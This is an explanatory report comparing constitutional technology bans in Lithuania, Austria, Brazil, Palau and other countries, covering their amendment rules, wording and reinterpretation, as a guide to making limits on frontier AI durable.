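# Technology Bans in National Constitutions and What They Teach About Binding Limits on AI

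## What it means to write a ban into a constitution

A constitutional technology ban is a provision in a state's supreme law that forbids a technology, or one use of it, on that state's territory. Austria bans nuclear power stations, Colombia bans chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and since 2025 Mexico has banned the planting of genetically modified maize. Most of the clauses in force date from the 1980s or later, and most concern either nuclear technology or genetic engineering. An ordinary parliamentary majority cannot lift any of them. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than an ordinary law.

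Anyone who wants a limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to survive a change of government faces the same choice of legal form, and the older bans are the closest record of how that choice works out. In this report, "constitution" means a state's supreme law, not the documents of the same name that some AI companies use to shape their models.

### Policy, law and constitution

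Government limits on a technology vary widely in strength. The weakest is a policy statement, such as a minister's speech or a published doctrine. No court enforces it, and the government that issued it can drop it the next day. An ordinary law binds officials and citizens, but the next parliament can repeal it with the same kind of majority that passed it. A constitution outranks both. In Lithuania, for example, a judge who suspects that a law conflicts with the constitution must halt the case and refer the question to the Constitutional Court, whose decision is final.

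*Retaliatory Constitutionalization* (Perez Bernardes de Moraes, 2026) compares how 45 jurisdictions treat nuclear matters in their highest law. It argues that this legal rank affects how long a commitment lasts and how easily a state can reverse it, but it does not measure the effect. New Zealand, one of its cases, complicates the argument. The country has no single codified constitution, and a simple majority could repeal the 1987 statute that establishes its nuclear-free zone, yet the article describes the statute as having nearly constitutional standing in the country's politics. Political attachment can therefore provide some of the same durability as legal rank.

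### The amendment rule

A constitution's amendment rule sets the procedure and majorities required to change its text. The *Constitution of the Republic of Lithuania*, in the official English version from the country's parliament, the Seimas, sets three levels of difficulty in a single article. Parliament can change most of the document by itself if two thirds of all its members vote in favour twice, at least three months apart. The opening chapter on the state and the chapter on amendment can change only by referendum. The sentence that makes Lithuania an independent democratic republic is the hardest to change, because three quarters of all eligible voters must approve, not just three quarters of those who turn out.

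Entrenchment therefore varies even within one constitution. Article 137 of Lithuania's constitution bans weapons of mass destruction and foreign military bases on the country's territory. Because it is in the chapter on foreign policy and defence, it falls under the easiest of the three amendment procedures. A quarter of the 141 members of parliament (36) or 300,000 voters can propose an amendment, which needs 94 votes in each round of voting. The threshold is based on all members, so 48 absences can block an amendment just as 48 votes against it can.

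A supermajority, meaning a required share of votes larger than half, can be much weaker if it is a share of the votes cast rather than of all members. Austria requires two thirds of the votes cast, with at least half the members present, so on a thinly attended day 62 of the 183 members of its lower house could legally change the constitution. Party strength matters as much as how the votes are counted. Hungary requires two thirds of all members of parliament, but for most of the years after 2010 one governing bloc held that many seats and amended the constitution without needing opposition votes.

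Rules on timing also make a constitution harder to amend. Lithuania's constitution cannot be amended during martial law or a state of emergency. If an amendment fails, parliament must wait a year before reconsidering it, and one that succeeds takes effect no sooner than a month after adoption. Courts may enforce the amendment procedure. In 2014 the Constitutional Court held a 2006 amendment to the article on the central bank unconstitutional because parliament had broken the procedure when adopting it.

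### The working parts of a ban

A constitution's amendment rule determines how hard a ban is to remove, but the ban's effect while in force depends on its wording and on the institutions around it.

A strict ban can still be narrow in scope. Article 137 of Lithuania's constitution restricts what may be present on Lithuanian soil, but it does not stop the country from relying on weapons kept elsewhere. Lithuania is already formally under NATO's nuclear umbrella, as Lrytas notes in *Liko tik vienas žingsnis* (2026). Brazil's constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes, and even then only with the approval of Congress. But "peaceful" can be read broadly. Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine for its navy under the clause, on the understanding that a reactor that drives a warship is not a weapon.

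Some bans have an exception clause, which lets a named person or body lift the ban in a particular case without changing the text. Palau's constitution lets voters allow nuclear weapons or power plants if three quarters of the votes in a referendum approve. In Ecuador, the president and the national assembly can together allow genetically modified seeds. The vote needed for an exception can differ from the vote needed for an amendment, and Palau's three-quarters threshold turned out to be harder to meet than the requirement for an amendment. Article 137 of Lithuania's constitution has no exception clause, even for war or allies, so anyone who wants allied nuclear weapons there has to change the text or persuade someone to interpret it differently.

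That second route, reinterpretation, changes what courts or governments take a provision to permit while its words stay the same. Japan is the famous example. Its constitution renounces "war potential", yet the Lowy Institute ranked its 2023 military spending tenth in the world. Lithuania has partly done the same. Article 137 of its constitution bans weapons of mass destruction and foreign military bases in one sentence, but Dainius Žalimas, as president of the Constitutional Court, explained in Lithuania Tribune's *Constitutional Court president* that the Court's rulings allow NATO allies to set up bases in the country. The ban on bases had therefore lost much of its force before anyone moved to repeal it, while the ban on weapons of mass destruction had not. The wording was equally absolute for both, so the difference came from the Court.

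Finally, somebody must be able to bring a case. A provision is self-executing if courts can enforce it without a further law. Article 6 of Lithuania's constitution, in the Constitute Project's *Lithuania 1992 (rev. 2022)*, makes the whole document directly applicable and lets everyone defend their rights by invoking it. But a ban on weapons gives no particular citizen a right, so someone who objected to a missile depot might struggle to show a personal injury. Members of parliament are better placed to bring a case. According to Timpul's *The role of the Constitutional Court of Lithuania*, they were the petitioners in the case that led to a March 2011 ruling, a landmark in the Court's support for NATO membership. A clause that merely sets the state a goal, as Hungary's does on genetically modified crops, gives a plaintiff a much weaker basis for a case.

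### The main constitutional bans

The table sets out thirteen countries' clauses. Status is as of 2025 unless the entry gives another date.

| Country | Year | Wording in brief | Amendment rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1947 | Renounces war and the keeping of "war potential" | Two thirds of all members of each house, then a referendum | In force, never amended |
| Palau | 1981 | No nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, nuclear plants or their waste without a three-quarters vote in a referendum | Majority of votes, and a majority in three quarters of the states | In force; a 1992 amendment eased the threshold for one treaty |
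| Philippines | 1987 | A policy of freedom from nuclear weapons, "consistent with the national interest" | Three quarters of Congress or a convention, then a referendum | In force |
| Brazil | 1988 | Nuclear activity for peaceful purposes only, with approval by Congress | Three fifths of each house, in two rounds | In force in August 2026; proposals to change it |
| Colombia | 1991 | No making, importing, possessing or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; no bringing in of nuclear waste | Congress in two successive sessions, the second by a majority of all members | In force |
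| Lithuania | 1992 | No weapons of mass destruction or foreign military bases | Two thirds of all members, twice, three months apart | In force in December 2026; repeal half complete |
| Switzerland | 1990, 1992, 2005 | Ten-year halt to new nuclear plants; ban on human cloning and on altering the genes of embryos; five-year halt to genetically modified crops | Majority of voters and majority of cantons | Cloning ban in force; both halts expired |
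| Cambodia | 1993 | Absolute ban on making, using or storing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Two thirds of the National Assembly | In force |
| Belarus | 1994 | Aim of a nuclear-free territory and a neutral state | Referendum (the route taken in 2022) | Removed in 2022 |
| Austria | 1999 | No nuclear weapons; no power from nuclear fission | Two thirds of votes cast, half the members present | In force |
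| Ecuador | 2008 | Country free of genetically modified crops and seeds, with an exception clause | Referendum, or two thirds of the assembly in two debates a year apart | In force |
| Bolivia | 2009 | Bars genetically modified organisms as a principle for treaties; another article leaves them to ordinary law | Two thirds of the assembly's members present, then a referendum | In force |
| Hungary | 2012 | State to promote farming free of genetically modified organisms | Two thirds of all members of parliament | In force |

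Several of these entries are bans only in a loose sense. Belarus declared an aim, the Philippines declared a policy, and Bolivia's two articles are in tension. Colombia's prohibition is as direct as any in the table, but the country has one of the easiest amendment rules. A count of "constitutional bans" leaves out how strong the wording is and how hard the ban is to amend, which vary independently.

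The index in Perez Bernardes de Moraes, which scores how far nuclear matters enter a country's highest law from 0 to 5, is a fair guide to whether a constitution addresses nuclear matters but a poor guide to how tightly it binds. Palau and the Philippines both get the top score, although Palau's clause allows exceptions only with three-quarters approval in a referendum, while the Philippine clause yields to the national interest. The index also groups Colombia with countries whose constitutions regulate the armed forces in general terms, even though Article 81 of Colombia's constitution explicitly bans nuclear weapons.

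### Mexico's two amendments of 2025

Mexico amended its constitution twice in early 2025, each time to restrict a product. The January amendment directs the legislature to penalise activities involving electronic cigarettes and vaping devices, and excludes trade in them from the constitutional freedom of occupation. The March amendment calls maize an element of national identity and requires farmers to grow it free of transgenic modification. It covers planting but not imports, which matters because a trade panel had ruled in December 2024 against Mexico's earlier limits on the use of imported modified maize. Both amendments needed approval from two thirds of the members present in each house of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures. The maize rule is set out in the constitution itself, whereas the vaping clause depends on an ordinary law for its penalties.

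### Lithuania's vote to repeal

Lithuania adopted Article 137 in 1992, while Russian troops were still in the country, and its drafters had most reason to fear Russian bases. Three decades later, the article hinders allies who want to deter Moscow. "Our constitution was written when geopolitical circumstances were totally different," President Gitanas Nausėda said on 2 July 2026, just after party leaders had agreed to lift the ban (Sytas, 2026, *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as ‘situation getting worse’*). According to the president, opinion was close to unanimous that the article should be removed entirely, and the leaders differed only on procedure (Venckūnas, 2026, *In Lithuania, legislators support removing constitutional ban on nuclear weapons*).

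Fifty members registered the amendment the next day, according to Großwald's *Lithuania Moves to Strip Its Constitutional Ban on Nuclear Weapons*. It cleared a preliminary vote on 22 September by 99 to 13. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian parliament backs lifting constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction* (2026) reports that it passed the first of two required votes on 6 October, with 106 in favour, 18 against and six abstaining. It needed 94 votes in favour. The speaker, Juozas Olekas, has set the final vote for 12 January 2027, so the ban still stands.

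The debate was as much about how the clause could be changed or interpreted as about deterrence. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian lawmakers advance bid to remove constitutional weapons ban* (2026) reports that Remigijus Žemaitaitis, who leads the Nemunas Dawn party, said only a referendum could change the article. The constitution, however, requires a referendum only for changes to two other chapters. Other opponents argued on political grounds that voters should decide a matter this important. Ignas Vėgėlė, a member of the mixed parliamentary group, said the Constitutional Court already allows allied bases as long as Lithuania controls and manages them, and that the same approach should apply to weapons. On that view, reinterpreting the clause would make repeal unnecessary. It would also leave the matter with judges, who could read the clause more narrowly in a later case.

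Vėgėlė also asked why the ban on foreign military bases had to be removed too. Xinhua's *Lithuania's parliament backs lifting constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction* (2026) reported that this ban would stay, but the Lithuanian accounts describe deleting the whole article.

Supporters of removing the ban say they have no plan to host nuclear weapons in peacetime. Laurynas Kasčiūnas, leader of the main conservative group, argued that allowing for the possibility of hosting them would itself strengthen the country's security. The bar on amendments during martial law strengthens this argument. If Lithuania waited until an attack and then declared martial law, it could no longer remove the ban, which has no wartime exception.

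Finland offers a rough comparison. Its ban on nuclear weapons was an ordinary law. The government announced plans to repeal it about four months before the Lithuanian party leaders met, and the repeal came in June 2026. Lithuania will need a little over six months from registration to final vote, if the vote goes as planned. The two-thirds rule has made little difference, because nearly every party already agreed. So far, entrenchment has added a compulsory pause and a second vote at which members can change their minds.

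### Brazil's peaceful-use clause

Brazil's nuclear clause has drawn proposals for repeal, but none has come close to passing. A third of either house, the president, or a majority of the state assemblies can propose an amendment. It must then win three fifths of each house in two rounds of voting, or 308 of 513 deputies and 49 of 81 senators each time. IndexMundi's *Brazil Constitution* lists the subjects that the country's eternity clause shields from amendment, including the federal form of government and individual rights. The list does not name the nuclear clause.

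In August 2026 Renan Santos, a presidential candidate for the Missão party, called on television for a constitutional amendment to let Brazil build a nuclear bomb. The jurist Clarita Costa Maia told Lopes (2026), in *Renan Santos repete Enéas Carneiro com ideia de bomba atômica nacional*, that reaching the three-fifths majority would take agreement well beyond any one party. She also said such an amendment would be the first on the subject since the constituent assembly. But Terra's *O Brasil tem bomba nuclear?* (2026) describes one that the deputy Kim Kataguiri, also of Missão, filed in October 2025 to permit nuclear weapons for defensive retaliation. Before that, a doctor from Paraná had gathered almost 21,000 signatures for a similar idea, which went to a Senate committee and moved slowly, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Nuclear Bomb Proposal Gains Senate Attention as Global Tensions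 Rise*. The idea has also drawn interest inside the government. In Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*, the minister Alexandre Silveira was sure that Congress would eventually have to review the clause.

The clause alone does not explain why Brazil has no nuclear weapons. The Rio Times dates the country's secret military nuclear programme from the 1970s to the 1990s, which would mean that it continued after the ban took effect in 1988, and links its end to Brazil's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. Kataguiri's text reflects the role of treaties. Besides changing the constitution, it would revoke the decrees that brought into Brazilian law both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Maia noted that Brazil could lawfully withdraw from both treaties but would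 face serious political consequences.

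## Austria's ban on nuclear power and why it has held

No treaty obliges Austria to do without nuclear power, whereas treaties help to explain why Brazil has no nuclear weapons. Before the ban, Austria built a nuclear power station that has never run. A joint venture of Austrian electricity companies began work on it in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 30 kilometres upstream from Vienna. The plant, with a reactor of about 700 megawatts, was the first of three planned and would have supplied about a tenth of the country's electricity.

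### The referendum of 1978 and the first ban

On 28 June 1978 the Nationalrat, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy that would have let the plant start. The upper house objected, and the Nationalrat debated the objection on 7 July (Nationalrat, 1978). Large demonstrations had meanwhile pushed the government into announcing a referendum, which it expected to win clearly, according to the conservation group Naturschutzbund. On 5 November voters rejected the law by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709 (50.47% to 49.53%) on a turnout of 64%, so the plant would have opened if about 15,000 voters had changed sides.

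The vote stopped one law but did not ban reactors. Parliament banned them unanimously on 15 December 1978, with an ordinary statute that Austrians call the Atomsperrgesetz. Its text in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (1978), is two short paragraphs. One forbids building plants that generate electricity by nuclear fission for the energy supply, or starting any that already exist. The other makes the federal government responsible for carrying this out.

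The company that owned the plant argued that the statute had expropriated it. It claimed about 7.2 billion schillings, plus demolition costs and interest, according to the court record on the legal database JUSLINE. The Constitutional Court found no breach of property rights. According to the summary of its ruling of 16 December 1983, VfGH (1983), the statute covered only megawatt-range generation for the national supply, and so closed off only part of energy production. In another ruling on the statute, also on JUSLINE, the court reasoned that the loss fell entirely on public bodies, so parliament had not sacrificed individuals for the common good and owed no compensation. Taxpayers bore the loss of a finished power station, and no private owner had a reason to fight the ban.

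Austria's nuclear debate continued after the referendum, although *Wendepunkte und Kontinuitäten* (Forum Politische Bildung, 1998), a collection on turning points in Austrian democracy, calls the vote the debate's surprising end. In 1980 a popular petition, a procedure by which citizens can put a proposal before parliament, sought the statute's repeal through a two-sentence bill, printed as *Volksbegehren betreffend die Aufhebung des Atomsperrgesetzes* (1980). Attempts to reverse the ban faded only after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

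### Why parliament moved the ban into the constitution

By 1997 the statute had lasted almost two decades, and all five parties in parliament opposed nuclear power. The push to give the 1978 statute constitutional rank came from another petition, which 248,787 people signed. That was 4.34% of those entitled to sign, and well above the 100,000 signatures that oblige parliament to consider a petition. Its text, in the Nationalrat's *Volksbegehren „Atomfreies Österreich“* (1998), also called for bans on nuclear weapons, on the final storage of foreign nuclear waste and on most nuclear transports. The organisers wanted the statute better protected against dilution and repeal, and said they were acting then because Europe was changing quickly and Austria had begun to debate joining NATO.

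The government had promised a constitutional bill by March 1998. Half a year after that deadline, the Green deputies Pollet-Kammerlander and Moser pointed this out when they tabled their own draft, *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1998). The committee that handled the petition concentrated on other countries' reactors. Its report, *Bericht des Umweltausschusses über das Volksbegehren "Atomfreies Österreich"* (1998), proposed eight requests to the government, several about plants in Slovakia and the Czech Republic and none about giving the ban constitutional rank.

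On 1 July 1999 the constitutional committee agreed unanimously on a text. In its *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), the committee explained that the public broadly supported the anti-nuclear policy, and that an act requiring a two-thirds majority would underline that support and ensure that only an equally broad majority could abandon the policy. Parliament passed the act unanimously, and it was published on 13 August as the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999). Entrenchment was politically easy because all the parties already held the position to which they were binding future majorities.

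### The act, paragraph by paragraph

The Federal Constitutional Act for a Nonnuclear Austria, as the English text in Austria (1999) calls it, has five short paragraphs. Paragraph 1 forbids making, storing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons in Austria, and setting up facilities to station them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred Austria from making or owning such weapons. But the committee noted that the treaty, unlike the convention on biological weapons, does not oblige a state to do everything necessary to keep the weapons it covers off its territory. It read paragraph 1 as creating that duty for nuclear weapons, even those present only briefly or under another power's control. Paragraph 1 therefore rules out the kind of hosting that Lithuania's amendment would allow.

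Paragraph 2 forbids building facilities "with the purpose of obtaining energy by nuclear fission", and forbids starting any that already exist. This wording is broader than that of the 1978 ban, although the committee described the two bans as the same. It covers energy of any kind rather than just electrical energy for the energy supply, so a reactor that only heated a factory would now be illegal too. The act also has no size threshold, unlike AI rules that apply only above a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model).

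The test of purpose also exempts research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments rather than energy for use, so the university reactor that had run in Vienna since 1962 could continue. Fusion is outside the ban because the paragraph names only fission. Pollet-Kammerlander and Moser had proposed banning both, but parliament chose the narrower text.

Paragraph 3 bans the transport of fissile material, with two exceptions. The first covers material for exclusively peaceful uses, which the committee took to mean uses such as medicine, research and materials testing. Fuel for nuclear power stations and their waste do not qualify. The second covers any transport required by obligations under international law. The text does not limit this exception to treaties that Austria had already joined in 1999, so a new treaty could let reactor fuel cross the country without any change to the constitution.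 Austria had also belonged since 1995 to Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, which maintains a common market in nuclear materials. The petition's organisers had accepted a similar exception for transport required by binding EU rules. They and the two Green deputies had also wanted a ban on storing foreign waste. The act contains no such ban, although paragraph 3 blocks most of the ways such waste could arrive.

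Paragraph 4 requires parliament to ensure that victims of a nuclear accident receive adequate compensation, including from those responsible abroad. The committee explained that those who use or profit from nuclear power would be liable, and that the state would not pay for damage others had caused. The paragraph needs a separate law to take effect, and parliament had already passed one, the Atomic Liability Act. According to JUSLINE, it has been in force since 1 January 1999, seven months before the constitutional act appeared. Paragraph 5 makes the federal government responsible for carrying out the constitutional act. That act sets no penalties and creates no inspectorate, which matters little for power stations because nobody can build one in secret.

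The act does not mention electricity, so an Austrian supplier may buy power from a reactor just across the border, and households may use it.

### What repeal would take

Austria keeps many constitutional provisions in separate acts, and the same two-thirds rule protects them all. According to *Volksabstimmung*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Austria-Forum, a referendum is compulsory only for a total revision of the constitution. For a partial change, such as repealing the act that bans nuclear power, one third of the members of either house can demand one.

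In the National Council that means 61 of the 183 members. With every member present, repeal would need 122 votes, so it would take 62 opponents to block it, but 61 could force a referendum. This right matters more when attendance is low and far fewer votes can carry an amendment, because 61 members who were absent or outvoted could still send it to the voters.

### Testing the explanations

The ban was an ordinary statute for its first two decades, so constitutional status cannot explain why it held then. Since it became constitutional law in 1999, lifting it has required a two-thirds vote in parliament. No majority has wanted reactors in that time, so nobody knows how well the two-thirds rule would hold against one. The rule may have discouraged attempts to lift the ban, but the parties' attitudes to nuclear power would probably have done so anyway.

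Agreement between the parties better explains why the ban has held. Parliament passed it unanimously, even though opponents of the plant had won the referendum six weeks earlier by less than one percentage point. The parties treated the result as settled, and Chernobyl later made it politically risky to reopen the question.

Geography made the agreement easier to keep. Hydropower provides more than half of Austria's electricity in a normal year, and Zwentendorf would have added only about a tenth. But abundant hydropower doesn't make a ban inevitable. Switzerland also gets more than half its electricity from hydropower, and it runs reactors. In June 2026 its parliament voted to lift a statutory ban on building new ones, subject to a popular vote, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026).

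Imports also make the ban easier to keep. Austria shares a grid with neighbours that run reactors, including the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovenia and Switzerland, and can buy power from them when its rivers are low. Austrian politicians have therefore never had to choose between the ban and power cuts. The same trade limits what the ban can achieve, because Austrian demand can help keep foreign reactors in business. An accident at a nearby reactor could also still affect Austria. A Nationalrat committee report on a later petition for a nuclear-free Europe sets out the argument that emissions do not stop at national borders and that only binding European rules would be enough.

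Hostility to neighbours' reactors has probably kept the issue alive in Austria. In Klagenfurt, 3.8% of eligible voters signed the 1997 petition for a constitutional ban, while 13.4% signed one in January 2002 against the Czech plant at Temelín (City of Klagenfurt, 2022). Only 1.1% signed the 2003 petition for a nuclear-free Europe. This is one city, but with no plant of their own to argue about, many Austrians seem to have cared more about a specific foreign plant than about the general cause.

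### The lawsuit over the EU's green label

The constitutional act has no force outside Austria, so the government relies on diplomacy and lawsuits abroad. In 2022 the European Commission added nuclear power and fossil gas, under certain conditions, to the EU taxonomy, a list of activities that count as environmentally sustainable for investors. Austria sued on 7 October 2022, according to *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025*, a research note from the German Bundestag.

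The EU's General Court dismissed Austria's case on 10 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the judges accepted the Commission's view that nuclear power has near-zero greenhouse gas emissions and that no low-carbon alternative could yet meet demand continuously at sufficient scale. They found that the Commission had taken enough account of accidents and waste, and called Austria's argument about droughts affecting reactors too speculative. Only Luxembourg supported Austria, while nine countries supported the Commission, including the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, which all border Austria and run reactors.

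Austria appealed. Vienna.at's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable* reports the government's arguments that the court applied the wrong standard of review, that the Commission broke procedural rules, and that the Commission's regulation settles questions too fundamental for that kind of measure. An appeal can raise only points of law, so it cannot reopen the court's assessment of the facts about nuclear power.

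### The 2026 debate on small reactors

Karl Nehammer was one of two prominent former members of the federal government who spoke up for new reactors in 2026. As chancellor for the conservative ÖVP, he had criticised the EU's position on nuclear energy. In September, as vice-president of the European Investment Bank, he called nuclear power stable and clean (Fuchs, 2026, *„Stabil und sauber“: Nehammer lobt Atomreaktoren*). Vienna's climate councillor, Jürgen Czernohorszky, replied that small reactors are unproven and that none runs commercially anywhere (APA-OTS, 2026, *Czernohorszky ad Nehammer*). That overstates the case, since Russia has operated a floating plant with two small reactors commercially since 2020.

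Norbert Hofer, a former infrastructure minister from the right-wing FPÖ, went further on 1 December. He now works for Emerald Horizon, a company in Graz that is developing a small thorium-based reactor, and he wants to change the statute of 1978 to allow designs like it while keeping the ban on conventional reactors. A particle accelerator drives the reaction in the company's design, and the reaction stops as soon as the accelerator does. In the company's press release, APA-OTS's *Dürre-Perioden und KI-Zeitalter* (2026), Hofer argued that dry summers weaken hydropower while industry and AI data centres need more electricity, and that Austria risks depending on expensive imports from foreign reactors.

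Changing that statute would not be enough. The company's reactor gets its energy from fission, so paragraph 2 of the 1999 act would forbid it even if parliament repealed the older law. A separate petition, *Volksbegehren „Energieangebot erweitern“*, would amend the constitutional text by narrowing paragraph 2 to the fission of uranium and its decay and fission products, and by adding a paragraph that permits plants that serve to develop nuclear energy. The narrower wording alone might not help thorium designs much, because the atoms that split in them are mostly uranium made from thorium inside the reactor.

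Neither the other parties nor the FPÖ, the largest party in the National Council, had much incentive to support Hofer. The FPÖ's general secretary, Christian Hafenecker, said that this was Hofer's private opinion and that the party would not try to soften the law at federal or state level (FPÖ, 2026). The Social Democrats' environment spokeswoman, Julia Herr, accused the FPÖ of working for the nuclear lobby behind the scenes, citing a 2023 proposal by one of its MEPs that recommended nuclear energy (SPÖ, 2026). Both parties evidently thought that being seen as pro-nuclear would lose them votes.

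Austrian governments do abandon technology bans when they see a reason to. News.at's *Regierung beschließt Klimagesetz* (2026) reports that on 2 December, the day after Hofer's appeal, the cabinet sent parliament a bill to lift the ban on storing carbon dioxide, with a vote planned for January.

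## Palau's three-quarters rule and the amendment that bypassed it

Unlike Austria's ban on nuclear power, which has never blocked anything a majority wanted, Palau's nuclear ban blocked a treaty with the United States for ten years. This Pacific archipelago of about 15,000 people voted eight times between 1983 and 1993 on the treaty, which conflicted with its constitution. A majority backed it each time, but it never won the three quarters that the constitution required, and its supporters finally got it through by changing that rule.

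### Two provisions written against American advice

Palau lies about 600 miles east of the Philippines. The United States took it from Japan during the Second World War and ran it from 1947 as part of a United Nations trust territory, where it had the right to keep military bases. The US tested nuclear weapons on two atolls in the Marshall Islands, another part of the territory, until 1958. The tests forced people off their islands and exposed others to radiation, as the United Nations' *The Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands (Micronesia)* (1993) recounts. Palauans knew this history when they elected a convention to write a constitution in early 1979.

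A later lawsuit put the convention's work on record. One of the lawyers sent the Supreme Court's opinion to the UN, which circulated it as Simon (1986), *Communication from Ms. Anne E. Simon, Staff Attorney, Center for Constitutional Rights*. According to the opinion, a committee of the convention wanted to keep harmful substances out of Palau unless the people decided otherwise, and its draft required the approval of three quarters of all registered voters. The American negotiator, Ambassador Peter Rosenblatt, cabled that the draft might stop US warships and aircraft from crossing Palau in peace or war, and urged the delegates to drop it. The delegates kept the ban and added nearly identical wording to the article on treaties.

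Palau's threshold was eased from three quarters of registered voters to three quarters of the votes cast. On the voting roll of February 1986, the original version would have required 7,429 Yes votes, more than the 7,067 people who turned out.

In July 1979, 92% of voters approved the constitution. The legislature, worried about its negotiations with Washington, had the result cancelled and set up a commission to write a version that allowed nuclear ships. Only 31% voted for that version in October. In July 1980, 78% of voters approved the original text, and it took effect on 1 January 1981.

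Article XIII, section 6 of Palau's constitution (Constitute Project, *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*) bans the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear, chemical, gas or biological weapons, nuclear power plants and their waste within Palau's jurisdiction. An exception requires three quarters of the votes cast in a referendum "submitted on this specific question". Article II, section 3 covers treaties that give another state major powers such as defence. These treaties need the approval of two thirds of the members of each house of the legislature, the Olbiil Era Kelulau, and a majority of votes in a referendum. The required majority rises to three quarters if the treaty authorises the use, testing, storage or disposal of any of the listed weapons. Under both provisions, an exception to the ban needs the voters' approval.

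### The Compact and ten years of votes

Palau signed the treaty, the Compact of Free Association, in August 1982. The compact offered Palau self-government and about $428 million over 15 years, nearly $30,000 per person. In return, the US would take charge of Palau's defence, could use a third of its territory for military purposes for 50 years, and could keep other countries' ships out. The US saw Palau as a fallback in case it lost its bases in the Philippines (Slocum, 1990, *The Last Trusteeship*). A side agreement to the compact's first version would have let some nuclear substances into Palau, according to *Palau, A Challenge to the Rule of Law in Micronesia* (Butler, Edwards and Kirby, 1988), the report of a three-jurist mission for the International Commission of Jurists.

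| Date | Question | In favour | Threshold | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 1983 | Compact | 62.1% | Majority | Not approved, because the separate nuclear question failed |
| 10 February 1983 | Nuclear side agreement | 52.9% | 75% | Failed |
| 4 September 1984 | Compact | 67.1% | 75% | Failed |
| 21 February 1986 | Revised Compact | 72.2% | 75% | President declared it approved; Supreme Court held that it had failed |
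| 2 December 1986 | Revised Compact | 66.0% | 75% | Failed |
| 30 June 1987 | Revised Compact | 67.6% | 75% | Failed |
| 4 August 1987 | Amendment exempting the Compact | 73.3% | Majority of votes, and a majority in three quarters of the states | Void |
| 21 August 1987 | Revised Compact | 73.0% | Majority, under the amendment | Void with the amendment |
| 6 February 1990 | Revised Compact | 60.8% | 75% | Failed |
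| 4 November 1992 | Amendment exempting the Compact | 62.4% | Majority of votes, and a majority in 12 of the 16 states | Adopted |
| 9 November 1993 | Revised Compact | 68.4% | Majority | Approved |

Some of the votes failed narrowly. In February 1986, the Compact would have passed if 198 No voters had voted Yes instead. The 1993 vote that finally approved it produced 5,081 Yes votes, two more than in February 1986.

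### Gibbons v. Salii

In February 1986, Palauans voted on a revised Compact that the two governments thought had solved the problem. In section 324, the US agreed not to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons in Palau, but it kept the right to operate nuclear-powered and nuclear-capable ships and aircraft there without confirming or denying that any of them carried nuclear weapons. The Compact received 72.2% of the vote, and President Lazarus Salii certified it as approved. Yutaka Gibbons, the Ibedul (paramount chief), and three others sued.

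The government had two main arguments. First, it argued that Article XIII restricted only what Palau itself did, and that Article II, which governs treaties, does not mention nuclear power plants, so a treaty could admit nuclear-powered ships without a three-quarters vote. The judges replied that this would let Palau authorise foreigners to do what its own government could not. Second, the government wanted the court to read "use" and "store" in the constitution as they are read in Section 324, under which a warship carrying missiles neither uses nor stores them.

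The court looked to the drafting history, where the American objections were the best evidence against the government. Rosenblatt had warned that the clause would stop ships in transit, and the delegates had kept it. Voters had rejected the version that allowed transit and then approved the one that did not. Chief Justice Mamoru Nakamura wrote that "too much has happened" for anyone to declare that the provisions had no bearing on transit. The court read the clause's verbs as a general ban on bringing nuclear substances into Palau. On its reading, a reactor that drives a ship is in use, and a missile on board is in both use and storage.

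The court left alone foreign ships' right of innocent passage because that right exists under international law and does not depend on Palau's consent. But Palau needed a three-quarters vote to sign an agreement that allowed more. The court also found that the Compact let the US invite other countries' forces into Palau without the limits of section 324, and that this also required a three-quarters vote. Because the ballot did not include the specific question, the vote would have been defective even with a larger majority. The judges declined to strike only the offending sections, so the whole Compact failed.

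Lithuania's Constitutional Court interpreted an equally absolute ban to allow allied bases. Palau's court rejected that kind of reading, so approving the pact required either a three-quarters vote or a constitutional amendment. A spokesman for Salii told the Los Angeles Times, in *Not Enough Voters Approved Pact With U.S., Palau Tribunal Rules*, that the government was disappointed but now knew the legal ramifications.

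### Pressure and violence

The government first tried campaigning harder. In November 1986 the minister of social services told staff that the government expected them to campaign for the Compact and would no longer tolerate civil servants who opposed it. Another minister later wrote that employees could vote as they wished. Cultural Survival's *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, by a member of an observer team, reports that officials closed the schools so that teachers could campaign. Most of the $275,000 that the US supplied for the campaign and the vote went to setting up headquarters for the Yes side, but the Yes share fell by six points.

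The government then ran out of money, and in July 1987 it furloughed about 900 of its 1,331 national employees, in a country where the state employed over 60% of the workforce. Leaders told them that ratifying the Compact would solve their problems. Some of the workers camped around the legislature, many wearing red headbands, a recognised threat in Palau. The legislature passed a bill for two new votes, one to exempt the Compact from the three-quarters rule and one on the Compact itself. Santos Olikong, the speaker of the lower house, told a committee of the US Congress that he had voted for the bill "only because I feared for my life".

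Opponents went to court, and on 18 August the chief justice let the second vote go ahead but forbade officials to count the ballots. The next day legislators and furloughed workers sent letters and a petition demanding that he withdraw from the case or reverse his ruling. He did both within days. The Ibedul then made a deal with Salii that gave the Council of Chiefs a say over American requests for land, and the suit ended.

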